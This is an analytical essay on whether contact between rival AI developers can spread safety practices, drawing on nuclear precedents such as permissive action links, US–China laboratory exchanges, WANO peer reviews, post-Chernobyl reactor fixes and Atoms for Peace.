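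This is probably the closest precedent for the hope that contact will change Chinese conduct on AI, but its evidence has weaknesses. *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought* (Olson 2012), a review of the book, notes that Johnston relies largely on anonymous interviews from 1996 to 2001, and that secrecy makes Chinese security policy hard to study. Johnston also discusses cases that count against his argument, such as China's refusal to sign the land mine treaty.

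The nuclear test ban shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of social pressure. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing nuclear weapons. It signed the ban later that year despite deep reservations among its military scientists. Gill and Medeiros (2000), in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, attribute the decision largely to international pressure and an internal debate in which concern for China's image helped those who favored signing. When China announced that it would stop testing, it referred to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons.

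But Japan had also frozen its grant aid in 1995 to protest the tests. Some analysts thought China cancelled a test that autumn partly to avoid losing more aid. After China signed, Japan began negotiating a new loan package worth about $5.3 billion and later restored the grants. Gill and Medeiros still give most weight to China's image. The freeze also covered only grants, while most official Japanese funding came as loans. It is therefore unclear whether disapproval alone would have been enough.

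Social pressure should have most effect on conduct that outsiders can see. In August 1995 Asia's regional security forum encouraged its members to publish statements of defence policy. China issued a white paper on arms control three months later, but most of the information in it was already public. Mantilla's *Deflective Cooperation* describes how governments may create a weak institution to save face when they are under pressure to agree on something but disagree about its value. A safety agreement between rival AI developers could be weak for the same reason.

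Excuses are another sign of social pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the United States felt it had to explain its continued use of land mines in Korea, which it would not have done if it saw no norm against them.

### Imitation and local adaptation

Developers may also copy a successful leader's safety practices without checking whether they contributed to its success. Simmons and colleagues call this emulation. It requires a leader that others admire and practices they can see but, unlike learning, it doesn't depend on evidence that the practices work.

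A developer that copies a safety norm may therefore adopt it only on paper. Many countries ratified international labour treaties that guaranteed welfare rights, but ratification raised welfare spending only in developed countries. The others lacked the resources, though they may have signed in good faith. A new AI company might similarly copy a leader's safety framework without having anyone who can run the tests. Signs of imitation include borrowed wording, features that don't suit a company of the copier's size, and adoption that follows the leader's prestige more closely than its safety record.

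Borrowers may also change what they copy. The political scientist Amitav Acharya argued in 2004 that local leaders accept foreign norms more readily when they can fit them to existing beliefs and practices, a process he called localisation. In his main example, Southeast Asian governments accepted the idea of regional security talks, which suited their habit of informal consultation, but resisted proposals to weaken their rule against interfering in each other's affairs.

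If Acharya is right, engagement works better when somebody inside the rival organisation wants the norm and can present it in familiar terms. Finnemore and Sikkink similarly find that local campaigners with a minority view use international norms to strengthen their position at home. The version the rival adopts may differ from the original, so an outsider who looks only for the original could wrongly conclude that the norm hasn't spread.

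### Competition for customers

A company may start testing because a competitor is winning customers by testing. This requires customers who care about safety and can tell which products are safer. The benefit must also arrive fairly soon, since managers are less likely to give up something they value for a distant gain.

Simmons and colleagues expect competition to work mainly between equals. Evidence for this would be a developer changing its conduct after its closest competitors do, rather than simply after the most famous developer does. They cite research which found that developing countries were much more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors when their main competitors for trade and investment had signed.

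Competition can change a developer's conduct without any contact about safety, so it is usually an alternative explanation for a change that follows a meeting. Engagement can still help indirectly, for example if developers agree on a common test that lets customers compare models. But if customers care more about speed than safety, competition discourages careful testing.

### Practical help and tacit knowledge

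A developer may already want to run a test but lack the staff or methods. Suppose its managers think a test is worth $1 million, but running it would cost $2 million. If a rival's help cuts the cost to $500,000, they will run it without having changed their values. This is the simplest case for engagement, and it applied when the United States shared basic designs for nuclear weapon locks. Such help works only if cost or lack of skill was the obstacle.

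Written instructions often aren't enough to teach a skill, because part of it is tacit knowledge that people pass on by working together and can't fully write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded using written sources alone, and the successful ones had contact with people who had already built one.

Testing an AI model involves similar judgement. A tester has to decide how long to keep rephrasing a dangerous request, and whether a poor answer means that the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. An experienced tester may do this well without being able to state a rule. Learners often don't know what to ask until they have tried a test and failed, so a single workshop may help them little. They need to return with questions and try again.

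Working together repeatedly can also change what people value. Finnemore and Sikkink describe an older theory of European integration in which joint work on technical tasks gradually creates habits of trust, and suggest that Track 2 diplomacy may work the same way. Professional training can have a similar effect, since it teaches people what a good doctor or engineer ought to do as well as the skills of the job.

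If practical help explains a change in a rival's conduct, developers that already wanted to test but couldn't should improve the most. Their testing may also get worse if the visits stop before they have trained their own staff.

### Threats and conditional rewards

Coercion differs from engagement, although both can take place in the same meetings. In coercion, a stronger party changes what a weaker one gains or loses, for example by offering advanced chips in return for a safety promise or threatening to withhold them. The weaker party may comply without learning anything or accepting any norm. To show coercion, Simmons and colleagues would look for a powerful party that wanted the change, a way for it to apply pressure, and more compliance from those who depend most on that party. Conduct that lapses when the reward ends would be a further sign of coercion.

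A rival that appears to yield to outside pressure may be doing what some of its own people already wanted. Some governments seem to seek International Monetary Fund loans because they want outsiders to impose conditions that they already favour. A company's safety team might similarly welcome a foreign demand that strengthens its position against the company's managers.

### How contact can backfire

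If people come to see a safety norm as a foreign attempt to hold them back, its local supporters may find it harder to defend. Political disputes can also interrupt contact. China withheld its arms trade figures for 1997 and 1998 from a UN register to protest an American entry listing exports to Taiwan. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, military exchanges with the Americans were among the first things China cut. Engagement may therefore stop during a crisis, when a misunderstanding could do the most damage.

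Engagement also depends on go-betweens whom both sides trust. Soviet scientists had influence in Moscow because of the posts they held, but Americans had reason to doubt their independence for the same reason. Officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists at these meetings as amateurs.

A government can also silence a go-between, as the Soviet authorities did when they exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov for seven years. After returning, Sakharov argued publicly that Reagan's missile defence would never be militarily significant and need not block arms cuts. The leadership endorsed that view two weeks later, according to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*. He may have persuaded the leaders, or they may already have been moving that way and found his support useful. At an AI company, a researcher who returns from a rival's workshop and asks to delay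 a model could lose the managers' trust, especially if the rival then releases its own.

Safety aid can also encourage more risk-taking, as RAND warns. Suppose a technique cuts a model's chance of causing a serious accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent per use, and the developer responds by expanding from 10 risky uses to 30. The expected number of accidents rises from 0.1 (10 × 0.01) to 0.15 (30 × 0.005). The aid would reduce expected accidents only if the developer kept to fewer than 20 risky uses. The danger is therefore greatest with a developer that had been holding back because its systems were unreliable, and smallest with one that was already using them wherever it could.

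## Sharing nuclear weapon safety with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan

The United States has offered help with protecting nuclear weapons to four states it did not fully trust. It told the Soviet Union about coded locks in the early 1960s and worked closely with Russia on warhead security from 1994 to 2007, but it gave China and Pakistan much less. These cases are probably the closest precedents for helping a rival AI developer with safety, since the help concerned the rival's most dangerous technology and the Americans had secrets to protect.

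The disclosure to the Soviet Union came during the years of the Berlin and Cuban crises, yet forty years later Pakistan, a partner against al-Qaeda, received no complex safety devices. In a 2024 study, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding used archives and 20 interviews to compare the four cases. He wanted to explain why a state that would benefit from a rival's safer arsenal sometimes shares safety technology and sometimes withholds it.

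### What the locks do

Such a coded lock is called a permissive action link (PAL). In a prototype that American weapons scientists described in January 1961, a decoder buried inside the weapon kept the arming circuits disconnected until it received the correct signal. A thief would have had to take the bomb apart and rebuild it to bypass the decoder. The earliest locks in use were simpler, with three-digit mechanical combinations. The most advanced ones take 12-digit codes and disable the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock.

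American officials originally wanted permissive action links (PALs) to prevent an ally from seizing a nuclear weapon or a disturbed individual from firing one. American inspectors in Germany had found an armed aircraft on the runway with a German pilot in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies in Europe until there were plans to fit the weapons with PALs.

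American commanders resisted the locks for a long time. They eventually accepted them, partly because the locks let them spread weapons more widely in a crisis without losing control. RAND warns that AI safety aid could encourage risk-taking in the same way.

### Ding's two variables

Ding's explanation combines the complexity of the technology with the depth of technical cooperation. A competent engineer can use a simple technique after hearing the basic idea, but a complex one is closely tied to the warhead's design and takes tacit knowledge to use. Cooperation is deep when scientists on both sides have worked together long enough to trust each other and to know what they can safely discuss.

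On this account, which fits all four cases, a state can share a simple technique with a rival it has barely worked with, but will share a complex one only if the two already cooperate closely.

| Recipient | Technique at issue | Technical cooperation | What the United States provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple: the idea of a coded lock | Shallow | The idea |
| China, 1990s | Complex: working PALs | Shallow | Methods of physical protection |
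| Pakistan, after 2001 | Complex: devices built into warheads | Shallow | About $100 million of basic security aid |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex: warhead security | Deep | Joint work on complex techniques |

Sharing a more complex lock gives both sides more to fear. Fitting an advanced lock requires knowing how the warhead's arming circuits work, so American engineers who fit one would learn about the recipient's warhead. Giving the recipient a design to adapt may reveal how American warheads work or how to defeat American locks.

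The country receiving help, for its part, fears that foreign engineers might find weaknesses that would help their government disable the arsenal in a war, and that an imported device might contain a hidden off-switch.

Under Ding's distinction, the PAL counts as simple in the Soviet case and complex in the Chinese one, because the Americans gave the Soviet Union an idea, while China wanted working technology. The Americans had disclosed the idea partly in a public speech, so Chinese engineers could have learned of it too. They asked for help anyway, which suggests that the idea alone was not enough. This supports the distinction, but it also means that complexity depends partly on the recipient's skill.

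The study explains when states share safety technology. Whether the recipient then behaves more safely is a separate matter, which needs other evidence.

### Did the Soviet Union get its locks from the United States?

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the new coded locks in a public speech. Americans also raised the idea at a Pugwash meeting and directly with Soviet representatives. This posed little risk to the United States, because knowing that a coded lock exists doesn't help anyone open it.

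It is much less certain that sharing led to Soviet locks. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a system that was centralised from the start. The earliest Soviet weapons were stored as components that specialised crews had to assemble. From 1958 a separate directorate of the defence ministry looked after the warheads, and early ballistic missiles were kept on duty without them. A government that keeps its warheads apart from its missiles has less need for a lock. Podvig writes that blocking devices similar to PALs came "much later".

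The need for technical controls grew in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union began putting missiles in silos with warheads attached and handing them to missile crews. It also made its first serious study of nuclear strategy and began designing a more robust command system. The designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Soviet leaders therefore had their own reasons to want technical controls, regardless of what they had heard from Americans.

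The Soviets may have turned down American help. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, wrote that Soviet officials showed no interest when Americans approached them about permissive action links (PALs) in 1971, and that the Soviets relied on layers of people watching each other.

Soviet engineers did more than copy the Americans, and in some respects went further. By 1991 all Soviet long-range weapons had electronic locks, including those at sea, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), while most American naval weapons had none. Soviet missiles, unlike American ones, also carried explosive charges that could destroy them after a mistaken launch.

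The American disclosure may have brought the idea to Soviet officials' attention sooner. But the long delay, the change in how the Soviet Union deployed its missiles and the differences between the two systems make it plausible that the Soviet Union developed its system independently. A Soviet design document that cited the American locks, or a distinctive feature borrowed from them, would be much stronger evidence of American influence than the order of events.

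### Did the locks change conduct?

The best test of the Soviet locks came during the attempted coup of August 1991. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, told the Los Angeles Times that three senior Soviet commanders had agreed among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters. Blair found it "unsettling" that the main obstacle to a launch was the opposition of individual officers. The episode shows that safety still depended on what the officers thought they ought to do, but not whether the locks would have held, because nobody tried to launch.

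The United States was slow to follow its own norm. When two NATO members clashed in 1974, the US defense secretary learned that many American tactical weapons still had no PALs, and the military took about two more years to finish installing them. Blair also said that the Air Force kept the unlock code in its missile silos at eight zeros for years, which it denies. If he is right, the Air Force had the locks without really adopting the norm.

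PALs are also unusually attractive to governments as safety devices, because they strengthen leaders' control over their own forces without reducing what the weapons can do. An AI developer has a similar interest in stopping its own staff from misusing a model, but much less interest in a test that could delay a profitable release. Even proof that American advice influenced the Soviet Union would therefore be little evidence for premise 3, that contact changes a rival's conduct when being careful requires a sacrifice.

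### Russia: working together on complex techniques

The United States and Russia set up the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange in 1994. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together on storing and monitoring nuclear material and on ways to verify disarmament. To limit leaks, they agreed on security rules in advance and mostly shared procedures and general techniques instead of specific designs.

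The Russian case is Ding's main example of deep cooperation making complex help possible. The two sides began building trust before the formal exchange. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, first visited Russia's weapons laboratories in 1992, and the American and Russian laboratories then built a programme of direct cooperation between their scientists.

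But Russia differed from China and Pakistan in other ways. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, and Americans feared that unpaid staff and weak security would let nuclear material get out. This gave Washington an unusually strong reason to offer help and Moscow to accept it. The two countries were also nearly equal in nuclear weapons experience. Hecker (2026) notes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China had carried out only about 45. Russian scientists had less to learn about weapons from the Americans than Chinese scientists did, so a leak would have done less harm.

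The Russian case shows that rivals can work together on sensitive safety techniques for more than a decade, but trust between scientists might not have been enough without the emergency and the near-equality.

### Pakistan: aid that stayed outside the warhead

After the September 2001 attacks, American officials worried that extremists might obtain a Pakistani weapon. The United States spent about $100 million on basic security, including helicopters, night-vision goggles, detection equipment and training. It provided no complex devices for the weapons themselves.

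Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock for their warheads might contain a hidden off-switch, and accepting one could have revealed how the weapons worked or where they were. The United States also had legal concerns, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids helping states outside its five recognised nuclear powers to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and Pakistan is not one of the five.

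Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons have code locks designed in Pakistan, though outsiders can't verify this. If the claim is true, Pakistan adopted the basic idea even though it refused to let a foreign device near its warheads, as we would expect from Ding's account of simple techniques. The case would also illustrate that a rival may adopt a safety measure for its own reasons.

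### China's request and the laboratory exchanges

China first asked for PALs more than a decade before the laboratory exchanges began. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos who had worked on the case for PALs in 1961, became the first Westerner to visit the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Chinese specialists there asked for help with the locks, and Agnew took the request to Washington. Hecker writes that the Department of Energy refused because it believed the NPT didn't allow such help, a decision Agnew thought very short-sighted. The legal case for refusing China was weaker than it would be for Pakistan, because the treaty recognises China as a nuclear power.

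By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues at Los Alamos had concluded that Chinese designers concentrated on reliability and depended on careful handling for safety. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, meaning that an accident that set off the conventional explosive at a single point could have caused a nuclear explosion. They also seemed to lack the less sensitive explosives that make such accidents less likely. Chinese scientists said they wanted to work together on warhead safety. Hecker thought Russia might already have helped China with permissive action links (PALs), which are designed to prevent unauthorized use.

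Hecker planned to begin with basic science, build trust, and then move on to more sensitive subjects. The State Department approved contact in July 1994 but restricted it to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Six agencies supervised the work. Hecker recalls that most of Washington was worried about Chinese spying and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

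The programme held its first workshops in 1996. Its most important event was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian laboratory in Beijing. The demonstration showed Chinese officials how to combine equipment for guarding, measuring and accounting for nuclear material. Meanwhile the Americans lost much of their direct contact with the scientists who designed Chinese weapons.

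Shallow cooperation may have made it harder to share complex technology, as Ding argues, but suspicion in Washington was also keeping the cooperation shallow. If that suspicion was the main cause, more contact between scientists would have achieved little unless politicians had first agreed to it.

China's behaviour gave sceptics some grounds for caution. In October 1994 Chinese weapons scientists told Hecker's delegation that they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety. They carried out a test that same week without telling their guests. Hecker cites a recent history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, which says the test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads. China claimed a safety improvement, the use of less sensitive explosives, only from a later test in the same series, in July 1996.

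### The Cox Report and the replies

In 1995 an informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American submarine warhead, and some information on six others. A House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox investigated. Its report, completed in classified form in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. According to *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023), the report also alleged that China was using the laboratory exchanges to gather intelligence.

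A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah partly agreed. It found that China had obtained classified information by espionage, which had probably sped up parts of its weapons development by showing its designers where to concentrate. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it found no resulting change in China's deployed weapons. It also said that scientific contacts could be valuable for safety and command, and recommended assessing those contacts separately.

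Scholars at Stanford were more critical, writing that the Cox Report got some important facts wrong and drew several unwarranted conclusions.

There is therefore good evidence that warhead information was stolen, but not that it was stolen through the exchanges. The informant came forward in 1995, before the first workshops, so the joint programme can't have been the source of that material. Earlier visits could have been the source, because Chinese scientists had been coming to Los Alamos since 1978. The main suspect, Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted information, and prosecutors never charged him with espionage. Hecker says nobody has proved the allegations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

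Hecker ran Los Alamos for much of this period and championed the exchanges, so he is hardly a neutral judge. But he calls Lee's security violations "egregious" and accepts that intelligence gathering helped China's weapons programme.

### What the exchanges gained and lost

The clearest safety gain was in how China tracks its nuclear material. By July 1994, five Chinese specialists had completed long visits to American laboratories to study the subject. Hecker credits them with laying the foundation of China's tracking system, which China first applied at two nuclear power plants. This is fairly good evidence of influence because it connects particular people's training to the system they helped build. But China had also joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, which gave it a separate reason to develop such a system.

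Gains at military sites are much less certain. Hecker believes that cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites and that lessons passed from the civilian laboratories to the weapons complex. But he says he does not know how much the military side adopted, because the Americans lost direct contact with it after 1999.

Visits to China's nuclear sites gave the United States intelligence that helped it understand a secretive rival. Agnew brought rock samples home from Lop Nur, which helped Los Alamos study how explosions there would shake the ground. When five Americans visited the site in 1990, three of them worked on foreign intelligence, and the Chinese knew it. Hecker's 1994 delegation saw far more of the weapons programme than outsiders had before. A country receiving safety help therefore has reason to fear exposing its weaknesses.

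China may have gained most from learning how American laboratories work. Hecker argues that Chinese scientists cared less about particular weapon designs than about how Americans organised research, trained people and checked computer models against experiments. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory along similar lines.

Hecker credits this to Chinese ability, disputing the common American belief that China succeeded mainly by theft. A critic of engagement could reasonably call it a transfer of capability that no list of forbidden topics would have prevented. No one can measure how much the exchanges contributed, because Chinese scientists could learn the same things from published research and from American universities, where many of them studied.

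Ending the exchanges also had drawbacks. When China's government broke off contact between its weapons scientists and the American laboratories, the Americans lost an early discussion of warhead safety and of how to verify a test ban. China continued to build its programme and kept working with Russia's weapons laboratories on topics closer to weapons science than to security. Its arsenal kept growing after contact ended and may now hold about 600 warheads. Nobody knows whether continued exchanges would have made it grow faster or slower.

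Attempts to restart the programme failed over the wording of a letter. In 2004 General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter stating that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, could get officials in Washington to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The Cox Report had also hurt the Chinese scientists, because many people in China believed it and concluded that their famous weapons pioneers had relied on stolen work.

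### From the Beijing centre to the dialogue of July 2026

Civilian cooperation continued. When Hecker raised nuclear terrorism with Chinese colleagues in 2004, they said it was not a problem in China. Changing their minds took several visits and workshops. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the United States and China improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources from other sites. This looks like persuasion followed by practical help, although hosting the Olympics would have made any government more concerned about terrorism.

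In 2011 the United States and China agreed to create a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security near Beijing, which opened in March 2016. It trains people from China and the wider region to protect and account for nuclear material. A permanent centre can keep teaching these practices after the foreign experts leave, so it is stronger evidence of lasting adoption than a workshop or a joint statement.

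Stanford scholars also ran workshops with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020. Brandt and Hecker explain that the scholars largely avoided the risk of transferring technology by focusing on which threats to prepare for and what a security system would need to do. They assumed China could by then build whatever equipment it wanted. The participants worked through smuggling and "dirty bomb" scenarios together until the pandemic stopped the meetings.

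Strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement" between the governments on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American nonprofit. On 28 and 29 July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations held unofficial (Track 2) talks at the Beijing centre, as they have several times since 2018. The experts discussed the use of AI in guarding nuclear sites, the security of new reactor designs, and norms against attacking peaceful nuclear facilities. They identified common goals and next steps, but only the governments could turn these into policy.

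### Simple and deeply integrated safety techniques

Ding's study suggests that rivals can share simple safety ideas even when relations are bad. An AI developer could say publicly that it tests whether its models can help someone make pathogens, and describe the method in general terms. This requires little trust and reveals little about how to build a stronger model. As with the Soviet locks, though, the developer can't make a rival use the idea and may never learn whether it made any difference.

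Deeply integrated techniques are harder to share. Suppose one developer wants to help a rival install monitoring inside the rival's training system. The developer's engineers would probably need to see the rival's code and training methods, and they might reveal their own methods while explaining the tool. The rival might fear that the software contained a back door. As with warheads, each side would have something to lose even if both wanted the monitoring to work.

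The Russian exchange suggests that years of joint work under rules agreed in advance can make these risks acceptable. Developers who expect to need such help in an emergency would have to start well before it. But even an unproven accusation can end this work. The Chinese exchanges ended over an accusation of spying, although nobody proved that they were the source of the leak.

The Stanford workshops suggest a compromise in which two developers could analyse the same threats and agree on what a safeguard must achieve, then each build their own. This would expose fewer secrets and remove the fear of a hidden off-switch. It works only if the rival can build the safeguard alone, which Chinese nuclear engineers could do by 2014 but perhaps not when they asked Agnew for help in 1982.

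## Reactor safety after Chernobyl, and civil nuclear aid that helped weapons programmes

Both sides of the argument can cite civil nuclear power as a precedent. Since 1979, companies that run reactors have inspected each other's plants and shared accounts of their mistakes, even across the Cold War divide. In the same decades, governments supplied other countries with reactors and training for peaceful use, and a few recipients used that help to build nuclear weapons.

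### Operators who inspect one another

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Later that year the American companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants, though no law required them to. Devanney, a blogger who much prefers INPO to the government's inspectors, writes that INPO sent experienced plant operators who knew where to look for problems. Membership is voluntary in theory, but a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. The companies also have a direct financial interest in each other's safety, because the Price-Anderson Act makes them all help pay for a very large accident at any American reactor.

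Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argued that INPO became a major force behind better safety, although people usually expect industries to regulate themselves badly. One careless operator could turn the public against every reactor, so careful operators had a reason to police the rest. Rees calls this "communitarian regulation". The idea fits well with what happened in Germany after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, when the government shut eight reactors within months, though none of them had failed.

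INPO was only partly responsible for the improvement. The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), tightened its rules after the same accident, and plants that broke down less often also earned more. Peer pressure sometimes needed the regulator's help. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its problems fixed. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators had slept on duty. Early in 1988 INPO told the company that its management was still failing, and the top executives soon left.

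The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 led operators to set up a similar worldwide body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). They founded it in Moscow on 15 May 1989, while the Soviet Union still existed. WANO copied many of its programmes from INPO, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. An international team carried out the first peer review in 1992 at Paks, a Soviet-designed plant in Hungary, according to WANO's history. By early 2000 half the world's nuclear plants had hosted a review, according to *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*.

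In a peer review, a team from outside the company compares how a plant runs with the association's standards of excellence, then reports the plant's strengths and what it should improve. WANO's *Peer review* explains that since Fukushima the association has aimed to review each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two, and that it also reviews decisions at company headquarters.

Operators mostly keep the results to themselves. Jeffrey Ding told Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research, that a badly run plant will share its data more readily if only other operators see it. Ding, whose study of nuclear locks compared four recipients of American help, thinks private shaming works better than public shaming in some of these industries. But this secrecy also means outsiders have to take much of WANO's success on trust.

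The reviews also have a gap, because WANO does not evaluate a plant's design or recommend changes to it, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). Fukushima's owner belonged to WANO, and the accident happened largely because the sea wall was too low and most of the backup generators were where the water could reach them. WANO has since begun checking how well plants manage the design features that safety depends on.

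### What changed Soviet-designed reactors

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type whose power could surge when its cooling water turned to steam. Soviet engineers began modifying the other RBMKs soon after the accident. They used more highly enriched fuel, added neutron-absorbing material, and made the emergency shutdown faster. Most of this work was under way before the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) existed, so exchange between operators can't explain it.

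Western help grew in the early 1990s. Governments paid for equipment and training, partly through a fund that the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development opened in 1993, and operators from eastern and western plants visited each other. This help probably improved procedures and equipment at many plants, but it is hard to say by how much, because Chernobyl had already given every operator of a Soviet-designed reactor a strong reason to improve.

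The European Union (EU) went further with three countries that wanted to join. It judged that their oldest Soviet-designed reactors could not reach an acceptable standard at reasonable cost. It made closing them a condition of membership and helped pay for dismantling them.

| Plant | Country | Reactors the EU wanted closed | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy | Bulgaria | Units 1 to 4, early pressurised-water type | Two in 2002, two in 2006 |
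| Ignalina | Lithuania | Both units, RBMK type | 2004 and 2009 |
| Bohunice V1 | Slovakia | Both units, early pressurised-water type | 2006 and 2008 |

The three countries made these costly closures to comply, but they did not come to share the EU's view of the reactors. In an October 2008 referendum, nearly nine in ten Lithuanian voters supported keeping Ignalina running past its deadline, though turnout was too low for the result to count. In January 2009, when Russia's gas dispute with Ukraine cut off supplies, the Slovak government decided to restart a Bohunice reactor that it had closed days earlier. It dropped the plan once the gas returned.

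Outside the EU, Russia modified its RBMKs and early pressurised-water reactors and kept them running for decades, and Armenia restarted an early pressurised-water reactor in 1995. Russia's operators belonged to WANO and had lived through Chernobyl, so the EU's terms, rather than exchange, seem to explain why the three candidates closed their reactors of these types. This doesn't mean that exchange failed, because a modified reactor may be safe enough to keep. Bulgaria argued this about Kozloduy's third and fourth units, which international inspectors had found much improved.

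### China's reactors

The case that exchange had an influence is stronger for China. Pan writes in The Foreign Service Journal that in 1981 the United States began helping China build a civilian safety regulator almost from scratch. By the late 1980s Chinese specialists were spending months or years at the NRC and American national laboratories. They later took senior posts at home and introduced the practices they had learned.

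The timing supports this account, because the training began a decade before China's first nuclear power plant started producing electricity. But China would have needed a regulator anyway, and it could have learned from France, which supplied some of its early reactors. American help may have sped up the adoption of good practice without being necessary for it.

China's record since then is good, with no reported reactor event above level 1 on the seven-level international scale. Ding says China often leads the world on measures of safety in nuclear power and civil aviation. This surprised him, because researchers tend to expect safe nuclear plants where a free press can expose violations. One explanation he is exploring is that industry associations work hardest to improve safety at their weakest members, because an accident at any one of them damages the reputation of all.

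Ding uses aviation as an example of local adaptation. American airlines encourage staff to report mistakes by protecting those who do. In China, people feared punishment for reporting, and according to Ding's interviews, the authorities responded by punishing people more for failing to report. This produced a similarly strict reporting standard through a very different norm.

In a 2019 speech, *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China*, Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, took a much darker view of Chinese nuclear power. He argued that Beijing had put expansion before safety and that its regulators could not keep up, and he compared them with American regulators before Three Mile Island. He also accused all three of China's big state nuclear companies of cutting corners in design, testing and safety procedures to save money. He said one subsidiary had turned down a recommended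 training programme that would have helped to qualify a new reactor design, which its parent company continued to market to Pakistan and Argentina.

Ford wanted to discourage other countries from working with China's nuclear industry, and most of his evidence came from one side. Still, his claims don't contradict Ding's as much as they seem to. Ford describes how companies behave, while Ding describes results, and careless companies can go a long time without an accident. If each reactor had a 1 in 3,000 chance of a serious accident each year, a fleet would have an 82 percent chance of avoiding one over 600 reactor-years, roughly China's experience so far. If each reactor were three times as dangerous, the chance would still be 55 percent. An accident-free record is weak evidence of safety, so Ding's measures of everyday performance matter more.

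The Taishan plant in southern China provides a closer test of whether an operator will act more safely when doing so costs money. In 2021 some fuel rods in one of its reactors leaked. EDF, the plant's French part-owner, said in July that it would have shut down the reactor in France. The Chinese operator had kept it running within Chinese limits. About a week after EDF's statement, the operator shut the reactor down, saying that French and Chinese technicians had discussed the matter at length. The reactor stayed off for about a year. Contact with EDF probably affected the decision, though by then the international press was also covering the leak.

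### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that the nuclear powers share nuclear technology for peaceful uses. Under the resulting programme, Atoms for Peace, the United States trained foreign scientists and supplied research reactors, and recipients promised not to use them to make weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, had to both spread nuclear technology and discourage its use for weapons. The agency can't punish states that break the rules, according to a review published by the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024).

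India showed how the bargain could fail. Canada gave it a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor peacefully, but no international inspectors checked that it did. It made plutonium there for the nuclear device it tested in 1974, and it called the test a peaceful explosion.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether India was typical, using more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a military threat. Even training scientists and supplying research reactors raised the likelihood. Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" help does not exist. He developed the argument further in a 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*.

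Civil nuclear aid might help weapons programmes in several ways. It gives a country trained people and material, which makes such a programme cheaper. It also creates a nuclear bureaucracy that may want a bomb for the sake of its own budget and prestige, and it gives the government an innocent explanation for buying equipment that would otherwise look suspicious.

The obvious objection is selection, because a government already considering a bomb has more reason to seek nuclear agreements. The agreements may therefore partly reflect its ambitions. Counting agreements also treats very different kinds of help alike. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor.

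Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) looks at power reactors instead of agreements. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries operated or were building a power reactor and never sought nuclear weapons. Only five countries began building a power reactor before seeking weapons, and only Argentina had one operating by then.

Miller compared how often countries started weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000. The rate was 0.51 percent a year in countries with a power reactor built or under construction, and 0.20 percent in the others. At those rates, about 10 percent of the first group and about 4 percent of the second would start a programme over twenty years. However, the higher rate comes from only about four countries. When Miller counted only working reactors, the rate was lower in countries with reactors (0.17 percent) than in those without (0.25 percent).

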